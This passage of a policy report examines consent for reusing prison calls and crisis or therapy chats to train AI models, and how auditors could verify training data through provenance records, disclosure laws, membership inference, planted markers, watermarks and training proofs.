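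A recording warning tells people that others may listen to their call, but not that the call may train a model. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, Securus argued in an earlier lawsuit over access to call recordings that prisoners have no expectation of privacy in their calls. A recording warning also does little to protect conversations that are supposed to be confidential. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) reports that lawsuits in several states accused Securus of recording prisoners' calls with their lawyers. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denied recording protected calls on purpose. No public evidence shows that such calls were used to train its models, but outsiders cannot check.

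Other authorities want similar tools. In October 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was seeking an AI system that could identify detainees and their callers by voice (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). The system was only a plan at the time, but it would directly affect relatives who are not in custody.

A separate opt-in would be an improvement because it would let a prisoner refuse to have his calls used for training and still phone home. But he might still agree for fear that refusing would look suspicious to the officers who control his daily life. American rules for government-funded health research address this problem by restricting the kinds of study that prisoners can join and requiring the review board to include a prisoner or somebody qualified to represent prisoners. These rules would not normally cover a product that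 Securus develops with its own money.

Securus has a better argument if it doesn't claim consent. Police can tap a phone without the suspect's permission because a law authorises the tap and a judge can refuse it. Lawmakers could likewise decide whether prison calls may train monitoring software, for which purposes, and with what proof that it prevents violence, since the recorded warning at the start of a call doesn't settle these questions.

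### Consent or prohibition

The prison case is extreme, but it supports a wider argument that consent cannot protect people who are in crisis or dependent on a service. Distress makes it harder to look for information and weigh a distant risk, and dependence makes it harder to refuse. The company that wants the data also writes the question and chooses when to ask it. Even better wording may not help much, and Tran and colleagues themselves doubt that notice and consent are adequate for chatbots. On this view, lawmakers should prohibit some uses even when the user agrees, just as an employer cannot make unsafe working conditions lawful by getting a worker to sign a form.

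Opponents of a ban on reuse reply that it would also override people who know what they want. Five of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed were willing to share their struggles because it might help others. One hoped her conversations would improve AI even slightly, because she didn't want other people "to go through everything that I've gone through." A law that stopped her from contributing would treat her illness as a reason to ignore her wishes, although many people with depression make much harder decisions about their own treatment.

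Bans could also hold back useful research, such as the Arabic suicide-risk classifier. Opt-in consent could limit research too, though less severely, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Kwesi and colleagues cite research showing that mental health data often come from people who are more willing to share, and may miss marginalised groups. A risk alert trained only on volunteers could work worst for the people who have the most reason to distrust it.

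Much of this disagreement would disappear if the ban covered only certain uses of crisis messages. The woman who wanted to spare others her suffering could still give her messages to a suicide-prevention project, and she would lose little if a company could not use them to sell phone contracts. A ban on all training with crisis messages would stop both uses and is much harder to justify.

Banning reuse for certain purposes is difficult because someone must decide which purposes are too far from the original service. A sales assistant clearly is, but a wellbeing chatbot for the public is harder to judge. In less clear cases, an independent committee could review the project first, and the service could then ask people for consent once they have recovered. Waiting would delay developers and leave them with less data, but people would decide in a condition closer to the one in which they make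 other important choices.

### One teenager's conversation

Suppose Ellie, who is 15, tells a support bot that she has started cutting herself again. The operator later uses her chat to train a better version of the bot's risk alert and to train a sales assistant for an online shop.

*Consent bundled into terms* would have prevented neither use. Ellie could have avoided them only by closing the app when she needed it.

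*An opt-out* would have prevented both if she had found the switch before she started typing. Under rules like ChatGPT's, switching training off the next day would not have covered that night's chat. Even if she had already opted out, giving a thumbs up to a reply that comforted her would have let the operator use the whole conversation. A parent could have turned training off in advance on a linked account, but a teenager who is hiding self-harm may well use an account her parents don't know about.

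*A separate opt-in* would have prevented both uses if the teenager had ignored the question. If the bot had asked her to "help other people like you" right after calming her down, she might have agreed out of gratitude. The operator should ask later, and separately for each product, so that agreeing to help other teenagers does not also permit using her conversations to build a sales tool.

*Broad consent* would have left the decision to the committee. If Ellie had agreed to "research that improves support for young people", the committee would probably have approved the alert and rejected the sales assistant. It could have done this only if the operator had been required to submit both for review.

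*Dynamic consent* would have let her allow the operator to use her chat for the alert but not for the sales assistant. If she never replied, the operator could not have used it for either. The request should appear inside the app, where her family is less likely to see it than in a text message. The operator could also ask her again when she turns 18.

A ban on unrelated commercial uses would have prevented her messages from being used to train the sales assistant, whatever she clicked, but let her choose whether they could be used to train the alert. A ban on training with any minor's crisis messages would have prevented both uses. The alert might then have learned only from adults' messages and failed to recognize how a 15-year-old describes self-harm.

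The best protection for Ellie would be a ban on using her conversations to train the sales assistant, with a separate opt-in for training the alert, which the operator would offer once she is safe. New York's law for teenagers provides only part of this, because it still lets the company ask for her consent to train the sales assistant.

Each of these outcomes depends on the operator doing what it promised. If an engineer copied the wrong folder and trained the sales assistant on Ellie's chat anyway, she would see no difference in the support bot.

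## Audits that could show what a model was trained on

Outsiders can use a finished model but normally cannot see its training set, so a company can break a promise about reuse without anyone noticing. Scatter Lab and Loris both left public clues to their reuse, but a more careful company might leave none. An auditor can look for evidence in the company's records, the access controls on the conversations, and the model's behaviour.

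### Linking a training file to a consent

A provenance record is a log showing where each part of a training set came from and which permissions covered it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed record that lists the datasets and their versions, the sampling rules, the code, and the start and end times of a training run. It also includes a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model file, so a customer can check that the record belongs to the model they received. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) would also record who set the criteria for including or excluding data, and when.

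These details help engineers reproduce a model, but they don't show whether anybody agreed to the training. A therapy app would need an entry for each conversation, such as this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Conversation 8841, therapy service |
| Consent | Version 4 of the form, answered 2 May: yes to the risk alert, no to other products |
| Client's age when writing | 34 |
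| Changes made | Names removed 9 May |
| Training file | Alert file 12, with its hash |
| Models trained on the file | Risk alert, version 7 |
| Deletion | Requested 3 June; removed from file 5 June; version 7 to be replaced by 1 September |

The consent form's version number matters because companies rewrite their forms. If the record contains only "consented", an auditor cannot tell whether the client agreed to let their conversations be used for a suicide alert or for "new products".

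When a client asks for deletion, the operator should use the log entry to find every file that contains the conversation and every model trained on those files. It should remove the conversation from the files, tell anyone who received a copy, and schedule retraining for the affected models and anything derived from them. The log can then keep the conversation's number and the deletion date without the text. A crisis line that doesn't want to store phone numbers could give each texter a random receipt code to quote when asking for deletion.

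Character.AI has told its buyer that it holds records of consent and training data, but an auditor still has to check whether such records are true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that lists the documents used at each training step. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The auditor checks that the document list matches the dataset the company registered, that the chain is intact, that its first and last entries match the starting and finished models, and that the recorded test results are consistent. These checks can expose later edits to the ledger, but not a false entry that the company wrote on the day of training.

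### What public summaries would reveal

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must describe the sources, say when they collected the data and disclose whether it includes personal information. An accurate summary for Tee, Talkspace's chatbot, would probably have to mention therapy records.

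The law would be much less useful against a product like the one Loris sold. Software that only labels a customer's mood does not generate content, and a sales assistant that only a shop's staff can use may not count as publicly available. A company could also describe its source as "licensed customer conversations" and say the data contain no personal information because the names were removed. The summary would not link conversations to consent forms.

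Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's AI training data disclosure law, arguing that disclosure would "eviscerate" trade secrets and take valuable information without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law because companies otherwise control what the public knows about their systems. xAI's objection has some force against requiring a detailed list of suppliers, but a competitor would learn little from a disclosure that the training data included "therapy conversations".

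The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers must use the European Commission's template to state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other services, and to describe those services in general terms. A provider that trained on conversations from its own therapy app would therefore have to disclose this in broad terms. But a therapy app company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually uses too little computing power to count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Act therefore wouldn't reliably reveal the reuse of therapy logs, and it doesn't require an outside auditor to compare the summary with the training files.

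### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space controls access to health data before a new use begins. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for data from medical records, wellness apps and other sources. Organisations that hold the data, except the smallest companies, must supply them on request. The system will therefore increase some kinds of reuse while supervising them.

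For a therapy app's records, the process would work as follows:

1. The app describes its dataset for a public catalogue.
2. An applicant tells a national health data access body who it is, what it plans to do and which data it needs. If it wants pseudonymised records, it must explain why anonymised ones would not be enough.
3. The body normally decides within three months, or six for a complex application. It checks that the purpose is on a legal list, that the data are necessary and that the applicant has suitable expertise and safeguards.
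4. If it approves, it issues a permit that sets out the purpose, the data, the people allowed to use them and an end date. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.
5. The app normally has three months to hand over the data. The body then has two months to make them available.
6. The applicant works in a secure processing environment, a computer system that restricts access to named people and logs what they do. They can download only non-personal data.
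7. The applicant publishes its results within 18 months of finishing, and the records are deleted from the secure environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

The permitted purposes include health research, which can involve developing products and training algorithms if the work contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or marketing, decisions that harm people, discriminatory insurance terms, or developing products designed to be addictive. A suicide alert could qualify for a permit. A wellbeing chatbot might, if the applicant could show a real contribution to care, but a sales assistant would not. Anyone who used the data for a banned purpose could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

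The access body must publish its permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days, so a client could find out which projects had access to the app's dataset. Crisis Text Line users could not do this for Loris. People can also opt out without giving a reason, but this does not stop projects that already have a permit. Countries may also allow exceptions for some public health work.

If an applicant wants to take a trained model out of the secure environment, the access body must decide whether the model contains personal data. It might if it has memorised a client's story. The body cannot tell by inspecting the file, so it will need to test what the model can reproduce.

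The larger gap is that the regulation does not cover private contracts. If a therapy app licensed its messages directly to a software firm, neither company would need a permit, although the GDPR would still apply. The app also would not need a permit to train on its own archive.

The rules on secondary use start to apply on 26 March 2029. They extend to genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories in 2031, and the provisions that let countries outside the EU join apply from 2035. In October 2026, ICT&health's *EHDS* reported that the Commission had published its first three detailed implementing acts, one of which covers how organisations must describe datasets for research.

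### Access committees and court-ordered assessors

Research institutions already use data access committees to decide who may use sensitive records. At the US National Institutes of Health, for example, staff committees compare requests for genetic data with the limits attached to each dataset. A committee can reject a project before anyone copies a record. It has less control afterwards, when it relies mainly on researchers' own reports. Like Crisis Text Line's committee, it can judge only the requests it receives.

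Independent assessments under FTC orders begin after the agency has accused a company of wrongdoing. They often continue for 20 years, with a report every two years. The assessor examines the company's internal controls, which a research committee rarely sees, but the company usually hires and pays the assessor.

Facebook's experience shows how such a check can fail. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that data about its users had gone to Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's 2019 order required the next assessor to gather and test evidence independently and not to rely mainly on what Facebook's managers said. An audit of training data needs the same rule. An assessor should trace a sample of training files back to consent forms and compare access logs with the company's list of projects, because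 a company with an excellent written policy against reuse may still have files that violate it.

### Why a good guess is not proof

If records of the training data are missing or doubtful, an auditor can examine the model using membership inference, a statistical test of whether it was trained on a given passage. The auditor gives the model the passage and measures how well it predicts each next word. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar new text, so an unusually good score suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

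A test that is usually right can still be too unreliable to support an accusation. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge a test by how many training records it finds while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 of the records the model was not trained on. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard. Even a test with that error rate would wrongly flag about 140,000 of Talkspace's 140 million messages if the model had never seen any of them.

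In practice the auditor would not know the error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring it would require training many versions of the model in the same way but without the disputed record. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training set and could not afford to retrain a large model repeatedly.

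Researchers have tried to estimate the error rate by testing texts that the model cannot have been trained on, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention new events, so they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. An audit using therapy app messages would have the same problem if it compared messages from a lockdown with messages from an ordinary summer.

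Another approach compares a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still give the real name a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles that use it. Private therapy messages mostly avoid this problem because few people quote them, but clients rarely leave equally likely drafts to compare them with.

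Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that tests often flagged records that merely resembled a training example. They describe a scenario in which a company defends itself in court by showing that the auditor's test flags records the company never used. Many clients have written something like "I can't face work on Monday", so a positive result for that sentence is weak evidence of whose message the company used.

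*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of flagged records that were not in the training set. If the limit were 5% and the test flagged 200 messages, at most about ten would be wrongly flagged on average, though nobody would know which ones. This could help a regulator decide where to investigate. The guarantee depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to check when the company keeps its training set secret.

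Extracting the text itself gives better evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce several unusual sentences from a private transcript, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a model may have learned from a transcript without being able to repeat it, so a failed extraction does not show that the company left the transcript out of its training data.

### Planting a marker

An auditor can solve the error-rate problem by planting a marker record, an invented piece of text chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues give a simple limit on false accusations. If the auditor draws the marker from *N* candidates and accuses the company only when the model ranks it among the top *k*, then:

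false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 versions of the sentence "My gym locker is number 000", one for each number from 000 to 999. A computer picks 482. The auditor adds only that version to the archive and deposits a sealed note of the choice with a court or regulator. Later, the auditor measures how well the suspect model predicts each version.

If the model never learned from the archive, the draw cannot have affected its ranking. The model may still rank 123 first by coincidence, but the chance that the computer drew the model's top-ranked number is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Accepting any place in the top ten would raise the false positive rate to 1%. If the auditor planted two independent markers, the chance of both ranking first by coincidence would be one in a million.

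The probability that the company is innocent is different from that figure because it also depends on the other evidence. The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of companies tested. If an auditor used the same marker to test models from 50 innocent companies, the chance of accusing at least one could reach 5%.

The auditor must plant the marker before the company finishes collecting the data, because a sentence added later cannot have influenced the model. Picking an odd sentence from the old archive and inventing 999 alternatives afterwards would not work, because the original was not chosen at random from that list. The model might assign it a higher probability simply because it sounds more natural. Auditors cannot use markers to find out how Loris used messages before 2020, but markers could protect messages that an operator collects now.

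Markers can also miss real misuse. The model may not learn a sentence that appears only once, and a developer may delete strange text before training. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) notes that random strings make data harder to read and that invented facts can change its meaning. In a therapy archive, the auditor should use dull sentences as markers and never stage a crisis that might take a therapist away from a client.

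A watermark spreads a faint statistical pattern across many sentences, which makes it harder to remove. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes rewriting a dataset with a secret key, then looking for the pattern in a suspect model's answers. An auditor can do this without seeing inside the model. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) notes that developers cannot easily filter out marked text if they cannot tell it from unmarked text. It also warns that the data owner may need to test keys first, because some can give misleading results. A therapy app could watermark the copy it gives a research partner, but it should not change the words in a client's own record.

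### Proving what happened during training

Proof of training data is meant to account for everything a model learned from, whereas marker tests check for one forbidden source. Some systems require the developer to save copies of the model during training so that a checker can repeat selected steps. However, *SciCheck* (2026) cites work showing that someone can forge logs that pass an earlier version of this check for less than honest training would cost.

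*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that requires fewer resources. At every update, the system records fingerprints of the training examples and of the model before and after it learns from them. It links these entries in a signed chain and repeats a random sample of updates to see whether they produce the recorded results. An outsider can then check the certificate and ask whether a particular piece of data was used.

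Tests of the system used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the main tests, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Although it repeated only 1% of updates, it almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to deliberately corrupt a model.

An audit that repeats only 1% of training updates could miss smaller violations. If a developer uses undeclared data in *k* updates, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 63% for 100 updates and over 99% for 500, but only 1% for one update, and a child's 40 conversations might fit into a single update. The developer could repeat more updates to raise the chance of detection, at greater cost.

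Liu and Sharma also make demanding assumptions. Their fast version uses a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. An outsider needs both the training data and the model to get full protection. The certificate can protect an outsider who has only the model against undeclared data, but not against a false claim that a record was left out. Someone who can only use the model online, as most customers do, gets neither protection.

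Zero-knowledge proofs could remove much of this conflict with privacy by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the company first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about both. This approach would suit therapy records very well, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that current proof systems require too much computation for routine training of large models. A small model that flags suicide risk might be a more realistic place to start.

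### Who pays, who can insist and what the auditor sees

The company that profits from training should pay for the audit, but it should not choose the auditor. A regulator could charge the company a fee and appoint the auditor, which would reduce the auditor's incentive to write a favorable report. Small helplines may need public money or a shared auditor. Under the European Health Data Space, applicants can be charged for assessing their request and preparing the data.

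European data protection authorities can demand records and enter a company's premises. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation, and a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit. A customer such as New York City can write a right to audit into its contract. In many places, an individual client can ask for her own data. But she usually has no right to inspect a model or somebody else's training files, so she needs a regulator or court to act on her complaint.

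An audit could expose clients. An auditor should start with file hashes, consent versions and access logs, which don't require reading any conversations. The auditor can also plant accounts containing no real person's words to test whether refusals are followed. If the auditor must read some transcripts, a small team should read them on the app's secure system, with downloads switched off and a log of every record they open.

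An audit can reveal private information even if it only answers yes or no. If an abusive husband could ask whether his wife's messages helped train a crisis model, he would learn from a "yes" that she had contacted the helpline. The auditor should answer such questions only for the person concerned, someone authorized to act for that person, or an authority with a legal reason to know.

### An audit plan for one therapy app

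Suppose the company behind a therapy app asks clients for separate permission to train its risk alert on their messages and promises never to use those messages to train a sales assistant. Before the next training run, a regulator appoints an auditor, and the company pays for the audit.

The auditor opens 20 ordinary accounts and opts each one out of all training. Only the app's clinical director knows which accounts they are, so that therapists don't waste time on them and engineers can't remove them. In each account, the auditor repeats a different dull sentence, drawn at random from that account's own list of 1,000. If a model was not trained on these accounts, the chance that at least three of the 20 sentences rank in the top ten of their lists is about 1 in 1,000. Three or more would be strong evidence that the app's operator had ignored refusals.

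The auditor also samples real entries in the provenance record, checks the consent for each one, and asks the app's operator to delete two of the planted accounts. After each training run, the auditor compares the file hashes with the access logs and tests both the alert and the sales assistant. The operator must provide the models themselves, because the scores shown to customers may be too crude for the marker test.

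| Violation | Most useful check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The alert learns from clients who refused | Provenance record; planted accounts | Caught if it affects many clients |
| An engineer copies the wrong folder into the sales assistant's training set | Access logs; file hashes | Caught if the copying left a log |
| Deleted conversations return in the next version | Deletion test | Probably caught |
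| A partner trains on transcripts it received for research | Watermark in the partner's copy | Caught only if the auditor can test the partner's model |
| One client's messages enter by mistake | Provenance record | Missed if the record is wrong |
| Staff paraphrase transcripts before training | Access logs | Markers probably miss it |
| Managers secretly train on a backup made before the audit | None of the planned checks | Missed unless an employee reports it |
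| The consent form misleads clients | Review of the form | Missed by every test of the model |

The auditor can reduce the danger from old backups by asking for a full list of them at the start and requiring the app to delete those it no longer needs. Managers could still hide a backup, so the plan should give employees a confidential way to contact the regulator and protect them from dismissal if they do. The auditor should also ask several clients to explain the consent form in their own words, because the provenance record would show valid consent even if nobody had understood the form.
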